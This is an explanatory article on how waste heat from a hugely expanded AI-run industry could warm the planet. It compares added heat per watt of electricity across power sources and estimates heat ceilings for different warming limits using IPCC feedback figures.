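# Waste heat and shared environmental limits when AI-run industry grows very large

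## Earth's heat budget and the problem of shared effects

Nearly all the energy that machines use eventually becomes waste heat. A power station releases some of it at the cooling towers, and most of the rest is released later, where the electricity is used, in motors, chips and buildings. Waste heat is now a small part of the planet's energy budget, but it would become significant if industry grew a hundredfold. That could happen through an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth of physical production once AI-directed machines can build more machines without human labour. The Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko wrote in 1969 that, at the growth rates of the time, the heat people produce would be comparable to the energy coming from the sun in less than two hundred years. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) starts from this passage.

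Suppose a company fairly buys a large stretch of desert and runs fusion reactors there to power data centers. No smoke or radioactive material leaves the site, no river is overheated, and nobody lives close enough to mind. The energy the reactors release still ends up as heat in the air over the desert. Winds carry that heat away, and the whole planet settles at a slightly higher temperature. The warmer climate also affects a farmer on another continent who owns no part of the company and has never dealt with it.

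The company is a holder, meaning any state, company, AI system, group or other actor that controls a share of the world's land, energy and industry. The atmosphere is a commons, a physical system that all holders use or depend on and none can fence off. The case raises two questions. The first is how large industry must be before the farmer has grounds for complaint. The second is whether, if holders divided the world's land, energy and machines among themselves, a share of the world could include a share of its climate. Holders could divide a right to release heat, but it is much less clear what dividing the resulting temperature would mean.

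### Sunlight in, infrared out

Whether industrial waste heat is large depends on how much energy the planet already handles. In *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) put incoming sunlight at 340 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole surface, day and night. Direct sunlight is four times as strong, but Earth intercepts it as a disc and spreads it over a sphere with four times the disc's area. Clouds, air, ice and bright ground reflect about 100 of the 340 watts, so Earth's albedo, the fraction of sunlight it reflects, is about 0.3.

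That leaves roughly 240 watts per square metre for the planet to absorb. Earth's surface area is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the total is about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 120 petawatts. A petawatt (PW) is a thousand terawatts (TW), and a terawatt is a trillion watts. Small changes in albedo matter. Darkening the planet from an albedo of 0.30 to 0.29 would add 3.4 watts per square metre.

Virtually all of this energy leaves again as infrared radiation. A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, σT⁴, where T is in kelvin and σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A perfect radiator giving off 239 watts per square metre, which is what Earth sends to space, would sit at 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. The actual surface is much warmer and radiates 398 watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases and clouds absorb most of that and radiate part of it back down. Balbi and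 Lingam compress the whole arrangement into one line:

S/4 × (1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴

Here S is the strength of the solar beam, A the albedo, Q the waste heat per square metre, and τ the effective fraction of the surface's infrared that escapes, about 0.6 on the figures above. The equation leaves out a lot, including convection and all regional differences, and Balbi and Lingam offer it only as a rough guide. Heat from a reactor adds to the left-hand side just as absorbed sunlight does, so T has to rise until the two sides balance.

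The outflow of heat increases with the fourth power of the surface temperature. Near present temperatures, warming the surface by 1 °C increases the outflow by about 3.3 watts per square metre if A and τ stay constant. An extra watt per square metre would then warm the surface by about 0.3 °C.

### Forcing, feedback and the slow ocean

A and τ do not stay put. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Ice melts and uncovers darker ground or water, and clouds change as well. Climate scientists therefore separate the original push from the planet's reaction to it. A forcing is a change in Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre averaged over the whole surface, before the surface temperature has responded. A feedback is a further change in the balance that the warming itself brings about. Forster and colleagues relate the two with a linear approximation:

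ΔN = ΔF + αΔT

ΔF is the forcing, ΔT the change in surface temperature, and ΔN the remaining excess of incoming over outgoing energy. The feedback parameter α is negative in any stable climate, because a warmer planet radiates more. Their estimate of α, built up from the separate processes, is −1.16 watts per square metre per degree, with a very likely range from −1.81 to −0.51. The fourth-power law alone would give −3.3, so the feedbacks cancel about two thirds of the extra cooling that a warmer surface would otherwise provide. Water vapour contributes most to this cancellation, and clouds contribute most of the uncertainty.

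The climate is at equilibrium when the imbalance has fallen back to zero. The standard measure of its sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which produces a forcing of 3.93 watts per square metre. Forster and colleagues' best estimate of this warming is 3 °C, and they consider anything from 2 °C to 5 °C plausible. Dividing the warming by the forcing, each sustained watt per square metre eventually causes about 0.76 °C of warming, with an uncertainty range of about 0.5 to 1.3 °C.

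This conversion is less reliable for waste heat than for carbon dioxide for two reasons. A watt released at the ground may not warm the surface exactly as much as a watt trapped higher up, though the difference is acceptable for rough estimates. More seriously, α moves closer to zero as the planet warms, so a linear rule probably understates the effect of a very large addition.

The ocean also delays equilibrium by centuries. Water can store a lot of heat, and currents and mixing carry warmth from the surface into the depths. Between 1971 and 2018 the ocean took up 91% of the planet's surplus energy, land 5%, melting ice 3% and the air only 1%. While the deep water is still warming, it keeps the surface below its equilibrium temperature. Warming measured during this period is called transient. If carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year until it has doubled, which takes 70 years, the best estimate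 of the warming at that point is 1.8 °C, about 60% of the eventual 3 °C. Temperatures measured while an industry is growing therefore understate its eventual effect.

Current data show the same lag. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), a yearly update of the IPCC's main figures, puts the net forcing from all human activity in 2025 at 3.10 watts per square metre and human-caused warming at 1.37 °C. If the forcing stayed at 3.10 for several centuries, the conversion above would give about 2.4 °C of warming. The shortfall should appear as an energy imbalance. With an α of −1.31, the value that matches a sensitivity of 3 °C, the linear equation gives an imbalance of about 1.3 watts per square metre, while the observed average for 2013–2025 was 1.12. The agreement is decent for a one-line model, particularly since the forcing was lower in most of those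 years than in 2025.

### Human energy use on the same scale

Energy statistics come in joules per year, so comparing them with forcings takes two divisions. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) gives world energy supply in 2025 as 600.31 exajoules, an exajoule being 10¹⁸ joules. A year has 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds. Then:

600.31 × 10¹⁸ joules ÷ 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10¹³ watts = 19 TW

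1.9 × 10¹³ watts ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres ≈ 0.037 watts per square metre

The International Energy Agency's total for the same year is higher, at 655 exajoules according to *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (E & M powernews, 2026). That is 20.8 TW, or 0.041 watts per square metre. At least some of the gap comes from different definitions, since the Energy Institute counts only commercially traded fuels, which leaves out, for example, firewood that households gather for themselves. The rounded figures of 20 TW and 0.04 watts per square metre are accurate enough for everything that follows. They slightly overstate the heat added to the planet, because wind, water and solar power mostly use energy the sun had already delivered.

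| Flow | Watts per square metre | Total, TW | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight absorbed | 240 | 120,000 | Forster and colleagues, 2021 |
| Forcing from long-lived greenhouse gases, 2025 | 3.58 | 1,830 | Forster and colleagues, 2026 |
| Net human forcing, 2025 | 3.10 | 1,580 | Forster and colleagues, 2026 |
| Surplus energy accumulating, 2013–2025 | 1.12 | 570 | Forster and colleagues, 2026 |
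| Heat from radioactive decay inside Earth | 0.074 | 38 | Balbi and Lingam |
| Human energy use, 2025 | 0.04 | 20 | Energy Institute; E & M powernews |

Human energy use releases about half as much heat as radioactive rock does, equal to a little over 1% of the human forcing of the climate. Balbi and Lingam make the same comparison using 2.7 watts per square metre, which they call greenhouse forcing. That number matches the IPCC's net human forcing for 2019, which includes the cooling effect of sulphate and other fine particles, but long-lived greenhouse gases alone contributed 3.32 watts per square metre that year. Using either figure leads to much the same conclusion. If people kept using energy at today's rate indefinitely, the heat would cause about 0.03 °C of warming.

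The greenhouse figure reflects gases that have built up since 1750, whereas the waste-heat figure reflects only one year's energy use. Carbon dioxide from a coal plant goes on trapping heat long after the plant has closed. Waste heat drops to zero when the machines stop, although the ocean would release its stored warmth slowly. It also rises as fast as industry grows, with no lag while a stock accumulates. Balbi and Lingam point out that this warming would persist after a complete switch to energy sources that emit no carbon dioxide. The desert company's fusion plants are about as bad as coal plants for waste heat.

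Global averages also don't show where waste heat is released. In large, dense cities it already contributes noticeably to local warming. This is mostly a problem for the city itself, and its government can do something about it, whereas the farmer's complaint is about the heat that spreads elsewhere.

### What one holder does to the rest

By these numbers, if the company in the desert case runs 1 TW of reactors, a twentieth of what humanity uses now, it adds 0.002 watts per square metre and eventually warms the world by roughly 0.0015 °C. The farmer could never detect that, and a court would be right to throw the claim out. If the company runs 1,600 TW, eighty times humanity's present use, its heat doubles the net effect people have had on Earth's energy balance since 1750. A heat ceiling, meaning the most added heat that keeps long-run warming from this cause below a stated temperature,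 lies somewhere between those two levels. Its exact position depends on the temperature people are willing to accept.

A hundred holders running 16 TW each would together produce the same 2.4 °C of warming as the single company. Each would use less energy than humanity does today, and could correctly show that its own plants will warm the world by only about 0.02 °C, too little to notice amid the ordinary variation between years. Inspecting any one holder's land would not reveal the problem, because the damage comes from the combined heat, for which nobody is responsible.

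The damage is not equal for all holders. They share one global temperature, but it produces different conditions in different places. Forster and colleagues find in their 2026 update that land had warmed by 1.81 °C by 2016–2025, compared with 1.03 °C for the ocean surface, and the Arctic warms faster than the global average. A holder whose machines sit in a cold region, or tolerate heat better than crops and people do, might lose very little. Even a holder with ordinary exposure has only a weak reason to limit its heat. If it owns 1% of everything that a warmer climate harms, it bears roughly 1% of the harm from its own heat but keeps all of the output.

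## Which uses of energy add heat to the planet

The desert company could cover its land with solar panels instead of building fusion reactors. Its data centers would use the same electricity and give off the same heat, but the effect on the farmer's climate would differ because the panels run on sunlight that was already arriving. Comparing the two options requires distinguishing waste heat (all the heat the machines give off) from added heat (heat the planet would not otherwise have absorbed).

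Added heat is heat that the planet would not otherwise have received. A factory running on wind power gives off waste heat but no added heat, because the wind would have warmed the air through friction anyway. If the factory runs on coal, all its waste heat is added heat, because the coal's energy would otherwise have stayed underground. A newly asphalted car park adds heat without using any energy, because black asphalt absorbs sunlight that pale ground used to reflect. Only added heat belongs in the Q of the energy balance, so power sources are best compared by their watts of added heat per watt of electricity.

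### Useful work turns into heat too

Engineers often use "waste heat" in a narrower sense, for the energy a machine fails to convert into work. Balbi and Lingam start from that definition:

Q = (1 − η)E

E is the energy going in and η is the efficiency. For engines that run on heat, η cannot exceed 1 − T_C/T_H, where T_H and T_C are the absolute temperatures of the hot and cold sides. With steam at 600 kelvin and cooling water at 300 kelvin, the limit is 50%, and real steam plants often reach about a third.

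The work a machine does also ends as heat, so over any period longer than a few hours, the formula alone understates how much a nearly perfect machine would warm the planet. An electric train turns most of its electricity into motion, and air drag, the rails and the brakes turn that motion into heat by the end of the journey. Balbi and Lingam set waste heat equal to total energy use for most of their paper, on the grounds that present technology wastes at least half of its input. A better reason is that the rest soon becomes heat too.

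Some energy use adds heat only later, or not at all. Part of the energy used to smelt aluminium stays in the metal until it corrodes, and some city light escapes to space. An industry that built copies of itself out of refined metal would store more energy in metal than today's economy does, though probably not enough to change the rough figures here.

A power plant that is 33% efficient leads to 3 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, 2 at the plant and 1 where the customer uses it. The total is 1.7 watts for a modern gas plant at 60% efficiency, and would still be 1 watt for a perfect plant, all of it where the electricity is used. More efficient machines reduce heat only if their owner uses less energy as a result. An owner who uses the saved energy to run more machines gets more output but releases as much heat as before.

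Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, are more hopeful about efficiency. They propose judging AI by an exchange rate, the heat it removes from the rest of the economy for each joule it uses. For example, they think tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing could save tens of thousands of tons of fuel by improving ship routes. The numbers are illustrative, and such savings run out once the ships are on good routes. Zhu and Zhu also expect the Jevons paradox, the tendency of cheaper energy services to raise demand for them, to cancel the savings unless something restrains growth. In their scenario of unrestrained growth, the energy AI uses eventually exceeds all the energy it saved.

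### Direct heat and carbon dioxide

Burning fuel warms the planet through both the heat it releases and the carbon dioxide it emits. Zhang and Caldeira (2015), in *Relative importance of thermal versus carbon dioxide induced warming from fossil-fuel combustion*, compared the two using a simple climate model. A new fossil-fuel plant releases heat at its full rate from the start, while its carbon dioxide accumulates over time. The forcing from the carbon dioxide exceeds the direct heat in less than half a year, or in about three months if the plant burns coal.

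The longer a coal plant runs, the more the forcing from its carbon dioxide exceeds the heat it releases. If the two are equal after three months, the forcing after 40 years would be 160 times the heat if all the gas stayed in the air. Oceans and plants take up roughly half, so the ratio is closer to 80. The gas also keeps trapping heat after the plant closes. Zhang and Caldeira find that, over its whole life in the air, carbon dioxide traps about 100,000 times as much heat as burning the fuel released. *Time scales and ratios of climate forcing* (2015) estimates that, for a single batch of fuel, the trapped heat exceeds the heat of combustion in under two months.

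Direct heat is a minor issue for any industry that still burns fossil fuel and vents the carbon dioxide. It becomes the main issue only after the industry switches to other energy sources or captures nearly all of the gas. Capture slightly increases the heat released per watt of electricity, because the capture equipment needs energy too.

### Reactors and hot rock

Fission plants run on steam much as coal plants do and add about the same 3 watts of heat per watt of electricity. Uranium left in the ground would have released some heat by decaying, but over billions of years, too slowly to matter. Unused fusion fuel would have released none. A fusion plant with a net efficiency of 50% would add 2 watts of heat per watt of electricity, and one at 33% would add 3. Neither kind of reactor can add less than 1 watt, because the electricity itself ends up as heat that the planet would not otherwise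 have received.

Geothermal power usually adds heat to the planet, because plants draw heat out of the rock much faster than it is replenished. The excess would otherwise have stayed underground for a very long time. Capturing only the heat that flows out of the Earth naturally would add nothing, but that flow is only about 0.07 watts per square metre.

Geothermal power can add a lot of heat per watt of electricity because the rock is not very hot. A source at 200 °C with cooling at 25 °C has a theoretical maximum efficiency of 37%, and real plants get far less. A plant that converts 12% of the heat it brings up must bring up about 8 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. Pumping hot water back down reduces the heat added by the amount returned to the rock. Geothermal power could therefore be among the worst choices for a large industry that wanted to limit its heating, despite its low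 carbon emissions.

### Wind, rivers and power from space

Sunlight drives the winds and lifts the water that rivers carry down. Without turbines, friction would turn the energy of both into heat. A turbine changes when and where that heat is released, so it adds no heat directly. The same is true of tidal power, because the energy of tides, which comes mostly from the Earth's rotation, would otherwise become heat in the sea.

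Dams and wind farms can still add heat indirectly. A dam replaces land with dark water, which absorbs more sunlight. *Photovoltaic fields largely outperform afforestation efficiency in global climate change mitigation strategies* (Stern, Muller et al., 2023) cites an albedo of 0.08 for reservoirs and reports that many need 4 to 80 years before the carbon emissions they avoid make up for the darker surface. Wind farms slow the air near the ground. In the simulations in *Climate model shows large-scale wind and solar farms in the Sahara* (Li et al.), this drag brought more rain to the desert and allowed the spread of plants, which are darker than sand and absorb more sunlight. Balbi and Lingam doubt whether these sources could supply an industry that keeps growing exponentially, but they leave the question open.

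All the power beamed down from orbit adds heat to the planet, because the sunlight that produced it would mostly have missed the Earth. Unlike the waste heat from a reactor on the ground, the heat lost in the satellite's solar cells stays in space. If the atmosphere and the receiving station together lose 20% of the beam, each watt of electricity adds 1.25 watts of heat. Orbiting mirrors that shine extra sunlight onto ordinary panels add much more, almost 5 watts of heat per watt of electricity, because the panels convert only about a fifth of the light.

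### Solar panels and the ground under them

Zhu and Zhu call solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" because both redirect energy that the sun has already supplied. For solar power, this is true only if the panels absorb no more sunlight than the ground did before. Panels usually absorb more, because reflected light generates no electricity, so manufacturers make them as dark as they can.

Balbi and Lingam work out the effect for a planet with albedo A, a fraction f of whose surface carries panels with albedo A_s. With sunlight averaging S/4, the panels absorb

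P = S/4 × f × (1 − A_s)

Without panels, the same area would have absorbed S/4 × f × (1 − A). The difference is the added heat:

Q = S/4 × f × (A − A_s)

Dividing one by the other gives the added heat for each watt the panels collect:

Q = P (A − A_s)/(1 − A_s)

If A is 0.3 and the panels are perfectly black, Q is 0.3 P, so solar power would heat the planet 30% as much as the same amount of nuclear or fossil energy.

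That number is hard to use because P is the light the panels absorb, and only part of it becomes electricity. Balbi and Lingam acknowledge this and describe their result as a lower bound. If panels convert 20% of the light, a watt of electricity requires 5 watts of absorbed light, and the added heat rises from 0.3 watts to 1.5.

The other difficulty makes the equation overstate the added heat over most of the world. A is the albedo of the whole planet, including clouds, and a panel on the ground does not darken the clouds above it. Donohoe and Battisti, in *Atmospheric and surface contributions to planetary albedo*, attribute 88% of the planet's albedo to the atmosphere. If black panels covered the entire globe, the equation would predict that the planet absorbs an extra 102 watts per square metre. The ground accounts for only about 12 watts of that reflection, and the panels could not absorb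 more than that without changing the clouds. In a bright desert, however, the equation understates the added heat, because the ground reflects more than 30% of the light that reaches it.

A better estimate uses the albedo of the actual site. Suppose 200 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of ground on average, and panels that yield 40 watts of electricity lower the albedo by 0.1. The site absorbs 20 watts more than before, or 0.5 watts per watt of electricity. This already includes the heat from using the electricity, since the light that became electricity is part of what the panels absorbed. The strength of the sunlight cancels out, leaving a simple rule:

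added heat per watt of electricity = drop in ground albedo ÷ fraction of the site's sunlight that becomes electricity

In the example, this is 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5 watts. Over bright sand with an albedo of 0.38, a solid sheet of the same panels with an albedo of 0.05 would add 0.33 ÷ 0.2, or about 1.7 watts. Over a dark roof or a lake, the panels barely lower the albedo, so they add almost no heat.

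Real solar farms have gaps between their panels, and measurements give a wide range for the heat they add per watt of electricity. Stern and colleagues measured an albedo of 0.17 over a desert solar field and 0.38 over the open ground beside it. The field's panels cover 43% of the land and are only 12% efficient, so about 6% of the site's sunlight becomes electricity. By the rule above, the field adds 3.6 watts of heat per watt of electricity, more than a nuclear plant does. Their figures for a temperate site in Germany and a tropical one in Panama give 0.7 and 0.9. Panels twice as efficient would halve the desert figure to 1.8.

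Other sites show smaller changes. *A mosaic of microclimates*, a review of wildlife and growing conditions at solar facilities, cites a fall in reflectivity from 0.31 to 0.20 in the Arizona desert. Across 116 sites studied by satellite, the average fall was 0.016. These figures describe reflection at ground level. Air and clouds stop some of the reflected light before it reaches space, so the effect on the planet is somewhat smaller, perhaps by a fifth or a quarter under clear desert skies. Even so, an older solar field on pale sand adds about as much heat as a reactor producing the same amount of electricity.

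| Source | Added heat, watts per watt of electricity |
|---|---|
| Coal or fission plant, 33% efficient | 3 |
| Gas plant, 60% efficient | 1.7 |
| Fusion plant, 33–50% efficient | 2–3 |
| Geothermal plant, 12% efficient | up to 8, less heat returned to the rock |
| Wind and tides | about 0 directly |
| Hydropower | about 0, plus the effect of a darker surface |
| Solar, 20% of sunlight converted, albedo drop of 0.1 | 0.5 |
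| Solar, same panels as a solid sheet on bright sand | 1.7 |
| Solar, desert field measured by Stern and colleagues | 3.6 |
| Microwave power from orbit, 20% losses | 1.25 |
| Sunlight from orbiting mirrors onto 20% efficient panels | almost 5 |

These figures exclude the warming from coal and gas emissions of carbon dioxide, which matters more than the direct heat while people still burn those fuels. Stern and colleagues calculate that their desert solar field, by replacing fossil electricity, makes up for its darker surface in about 2.5 years. The temperate and tropical fields take less than one year. *Net radiative forcing from widespread deployment of photovoltaics* (2009) likewise finds that the avoided emissions outweigh the darkening. But a company choosing between fusion and solar avoids the same carbon dioxide either way, so it should compare the watts in the table. Fusion adds more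 heat than solar on most ground, but might add less than solar on pale sand.

This extra heat would be hard to detect by measuring the temperature of the company's land. Stern and colleagues found that around midday in summer, the surface of the solar field was 49.5 °C and the open desert was 49.6 °C. The extra heat was going into the air, and the heat flow from the surface rose from 199 to 358 watts per square metre.

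### Simulations of desert-sized solar farms

Very large solar farms would also change winds, rain and vegetation, effects that no per-watt rule accounts for. Lu (2022), in *Impacts of large-scale Sahara solar farms on global climate*, simulated such farms with a model that includes the ocean, sea ice and plants. In the simulations, panels covering 20% of the Sahara produced 91 TW, between four and five times what humanity uses, and warmed the world by 0.16 °C and the desert by 1.5 °C. At 50% coverage, they produced 218 TW and warmed the world by 0.39 °C and the desert by 2.5 °C.

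Lu and Smith, in *Solar panels in Sahara could boost renewable energy*, describe a model in which dark panels heat the land, the hot air rises, and moist air flows in from the ocean and brings rain. Plants then grow on bare sand and darken the land further. The tropical rain belt shifts north, and the Amazon loses about as much rain as the Sahara gains. Arctic sea ice also shrinks. The model leaves out desert dust, which fertilises the Amazon and the Atlantic, so the effects far away could be larger than modelled.

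One consequence would be less power for other owners of solar panels. In related simulations, *Large-scale photovoltaic solar farms in the Sahara affect solar power generation potential* finds that changes in cloud cover reduce the solar energy available in southern Europe, India, eastern China and several other regions.

The warming figures in these studies need correcting before anyone compares them with figures for reactors. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulating the impacts of utility-scale photovoltaic installations* that the earlier Sahara simulations used an "effective albedo", the panels' real albedo plus the share of sunlight they turn into electricity. A panel with an albedo of 0.05 and an efficiency of 15% enters the model as a surface that reflects 20% of the light. Treating the electricity as reflected light is reasonable for the desert, since the electricity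 leaves, but it undercounts the heat added to the planet as a whole, because the electricity becomes heat wherever people use it.

Lu's 0.16 °C of warming doesn't include the heat released when the electricity is used. At about 0.76 °C per watt per square metre, it corresponds to about 107 TW of added heat, or 1.2 watts per watt of electricity. Adding the heat from the electricity raises the total to 2.2 watts and the warming to about 0.3 °C. Thermal plants with the same output would cause about 0.4 °C. The simple rule also gives 2.2 watts for solid panels that are 15% efficient on sand with an albedo of 0.38. Some of that agreement is probably luck, since Lu's model includes clouds and new vegetation and the rule doesn't.

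The same accounting explains why some simulations show solar farms cooling the desert. *Impact of solar panels on global climate* (2016) found that the panels alone cooled the region, but that the heat from using the electricity, mostly in cities, offset this cooling. *Solar panels affect global climate less than greenhouse gas emissions* (Physics Today, 2015) summarizes the results as nearly 2 °C of cooling in the deserts and more than 1 °C of warming in urban areas. In the global simulations in *Simulating Climate Responses to Large-Scale Photovoltaic Deployment with PlaSim* (Samanta and Rehfeld, 2026), low-efficiency panels warmed the surface and high-efficiency panels cooled it. A desert will cool if it exports more energy as electricity than it gains by being darker, but the importing region warms by more than enough to make up for it, unless changes in clouds or winds send more heat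 to space.

Chen and colleagues built a regional model that tracks the energy of the panels and the ground separately. For the solar farms of northwestern China, it shows daytime surfaces 0.9 °C cooler in summer and the air just above them 1.8 °C warmer. The model treats the panels more carefully than the Sahara studies did, but it covers only one region and can't show how the global average temperature changes. The Sahara results are best read as a rough guide to the size of the warming, and they deserve less confidence as a forecast of where rain will fall.

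### The least heat a computation can produce

For a given power source, the heating from a data center depends on how much energy each computation needs. Physics sets a minimum for one step. Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer put forward in 1961, states that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k_B T ln 2

of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a bit means forcing it to zero whatever it was before. Two possible states of the memory become one, and the lost distinction has to show up as disorder in the surroundings, which is to say as heat. Chilling the chip lowers the minimum, but a refrigerator then has to pump the heat back up to outdoor temperature, and the energy this takes cancels the gain.

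Zhu and Zhu say real chips use "orders of magnitude" more energy than the minimum, but they don't give a number. A rough estimate can start from a leading AI chip of 2025, which drew about 1,000 watts and performed about 2 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit arithmetic operations a second at its rated speed. That is 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 170 million times the minimum for a single bit. But each operation uses roughly a thousand logic gates, and if every gate erases about one bit, the chip uses closer to 100,000 times the minimum per bit. Much of the excess energy goes into moving data.

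Ordinary improvements could therefore make chips much more efficient before Landauer's limit matters. If chips became 100,000 times as efficient and the amount of computing stayed the same, computing would produce almost no heat. But people tend to use more computing when it gets cheaper, and a growing industry could eventually do 100,000 times as much, which would bring the heat back to its original level.

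Reversible computing might go below Landauer's limit, because the limit applies to erasing information and a computation does not have to erase any. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns one, so its inputs cannot always be recovered from its output. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can work this way. The machine computes the answer, copies it, and runs in reverse to clear its working memory without erasing information. Landauer's limit then applies only to what the machine eventually erases, such as old answers and records of corrected errors.

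Reducing this heat requires slower circuits and more hardware. In the simplest designs, the energy lost per operation is proportional to the circuit's speed. Running chips at a hundredth of the speed, with a hundred times as many to maintain total output, would cut the heat from switching to a hundredth. Leakage currents limit how far the heat can fall, and making the extra chips takes energy too. An owner short of money or time would rather run fewer chips fast, but one facing a strict limit on heat might accept using more, slower chips, and would probably use the reduction in heat to compute more.

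None of this helps much with the rest of industry. Melting steel, crushing rock and moving freight need energy for reasons that have little to do with information, and an industrial explosion would involve a lot of all three.

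## How much added heat the planet can take

The limit on how much heat people can add to the planet depends on both thermodynamics and how much warming people will accept. Lovins (1973) left out the second factor when he wrote, in *Thermal Limits to World Energy Use*, that the limit on energy use depends "not on technology or economics or politics but solely on thermodynamics". Published limits run from about 1 PW to more than 400 PW, mostly because they are based on different maximum temperatures, from a degree or so of warming up to the boiling point of water.

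### The ceiling for one degree

Let F₀ be the sunlight Earth absorbs, 240 watts per square metre, and T₀ the present surface temperature, about 288 kelvin. Before anyone adds heat, the energy balance is

F₀ = τσT₀⁴

Adding Q watts per square metre warms the surface by ΔT, until

F₀ + Q = τσ(T₀ + ΔT)⁴

Dividing the second equation by the first removes τ and σ, and solving for ΔT gives Balbi and Lingam's warming formula:

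ΔT = T₀ [(1 + Q/F₀)^(1/4) − 1]

To find a ceiling, choose ΔT and solve for Q instead:

Q = F₀ [(1 + ΔT/T₀)⁴ − 1]

For 1 °C of warming, the added heat is 240 × [(289/288)⁴ − 1], or 3.35 watts per square metre. Over Earth's whole surface, that is 1.7 PW, about 85 times humanity's current energy use.

For small amounts of added heat, the formula is almost linear. Budyko scaled warming linearly with heat in 1972, and for warming of up to a few degrees, his method and the formula give nearly the same result.

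More seriously, the formula holds A and τ constant, so it leaves out every feedback. Balbi and Lingam acknowledge that it underestimates warming. It gives 0.36 °C for a case in which the climate scientist Mark Flanner's simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

### What feedbacks do to the ceiling

The feedback estimates of Forster and colleagues imply a much larger correction than that comparison does. One watt per square metre over the whole Earth is 0.51 PW, so each of their estimates converts into a change in the 1 °C ceiling.

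| Process | Extra heat lost per °C of warming, watts per square metre | Contribution to the 1 °C ceiling, PW |
|---|---|---|
| A warmer planet radiates more | 3.22 | 1.64 |
| More water vapour, and a changed temperature profile in the air | −1.30 | −0.66 |
| Less ice and snow | −0.35 | −0.18 |
| Changes in clouds | −0.42 | −0.21 |
| Total, with small remaining effects | 1.16 | 0.59 |

The first row is close to Balbi and Lingam's result, as expected, because both leave out feedbacks. Including feedbacks lowers the 1 °C ceiling to about 600 TW of added heat, or 30 times present energy use. The desert company could add that much without exceeding the ceiling only if nobody else added any.

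Forster and colleagues' very likely range for the total puts the ceiling between 0.26 and 0.92 PW. Their range for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, which draws on more kinds of evidence, puts it between 0.4 and 1.0 PW, with a best estimate of 0.67 PW. A reasonable summary is 0.6 PW, give or take a third or more. The evidence rules out a very insensitive climate more firmly than a very sensitive one, so holders who want to be safe should probably plan for a ceiling closer to 0.4 PW.

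The limit would be even lower over thousands of years, because the estimates above leave out the slow shrinking of the ice sheets, which Forster and colleagues consider very likely to add warming on that timescale. Warming from an industry running at 0.6 PW might stay near 1 °C for a few centuries, but probably not for ten thousand years.

The ceiling limits added heat, so the amount of electricity it allows depends on the power source. Fission plants that add 3 watts of heat per watt of electricity could supply about 200 TW, while solar panels that add half a watt could supply 1,200 TW. The world now generates roughly 3.5 TW. At 40 watts per square metre, generating 1,200 TW from solar panels would take some 30 million square kilometres, a fifth of all land, so an all-solar industry might run short of land before it reached the heat ceiling.

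### Whether a watt of heat warms as much as a watt from carbon dioxide

Climate scientists worked out these feedbacks mainly for greenhouse gases, which trap heat higher in the air than reactors release it. In both cases, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat to space, but the amount of surface warming needed could differ.

Warming from below stirs the lower air, which may thin or thicken low clouds before the global temperature changes much. The carbon dioxide figure of 3.93 watts per square metre includes such quick adjustments, but the waste-heat figures don't.

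How much added heat warms the planet also depends on where it is released. People release most of their heat on land in the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, where warming tends to stay near the ground. Over the warmest tropical oceans, rising air carries heat high into the atmosphere, and the planet sheds it more efficiently. A watt of heat from today's cities may therefore warm the world somewhat more than an average watt of heating from carbon dioxide.

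For the global average, the error from treating a watt of waste heat as equal to a watt of radiative forcing is probably smaller than the uncertainty about feedbacks. Location matters more within cities. In *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, a review of research on heat from human activity, Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026) report that changing where a model releases the heat can alter its effect on temperature by as much as a factor of ten. That result concerns the air between buildings, where heat from a rooftop unit may blow away before anyone in the street feels it. The heat is still in the atmosphere, though, and still has to leave as infrared.

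### Choosing a temperature

Physics does not determine which temperature limit to use, so the next table gives ceilings on added heat for the thresholds that writers on the subject have used. The middle column uses Balbi and Lingam's formula, and the last uses 1.16 watts per square metre per degree. Multiples of present energy use are in brackets.

| Warming from added heat | Ceiling without feedbacks | Ceiling with feedbacks |
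|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 1.7 PW (85) | 0.6 PW (30) |
| 2 °C | 3.4 PW (170) | 1.2 PW (60) |
| 6 °C | 10.5 PW (530) | 3.5 PW (180) |
| 10 °C | 18 PW (900) | 5.9 PW (300) |
| 12 °C | 22 PW (1,090) | 7.1 PW (360) |
| 42 °C | 89 PW (4,400) | no usable estimate |

The figures with feedbacks are probably too high from 6 °C upwards, because the feedbacks strengthen as the planet warms.

Warming would be limited to a degree or two to avoid disrupting things people have built around the present climate, such as ports, farms and water supplies. In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, von Hoerner (1975) chose a limit of 1 °C because he expected anything higher to cause severe changes to sea level, cloudiness and rainfall. Human-caused warming has since passed 1 °C for reasons other than waste heat. The changes he listed are under way, but so far they look more like gradually increasing damage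 than a collapse, which suggests that 1 °C is a cautious limit.

Balbi and Lingam use 6 °C as a threshold for ecological collapse. The evidence for a threshold near this value comes mostly from the fossil record, where the great mass extinctions tend to coincide with temperature changes of more than about 5 °C. The comparison with waste heat is loose. Those episodes also involved ocean acidification and oxygen loss, which waste heat would only partly reproduce, but they unfolded over thousands of years or longer, which gave species more time to move than a fast industrial build-up would.

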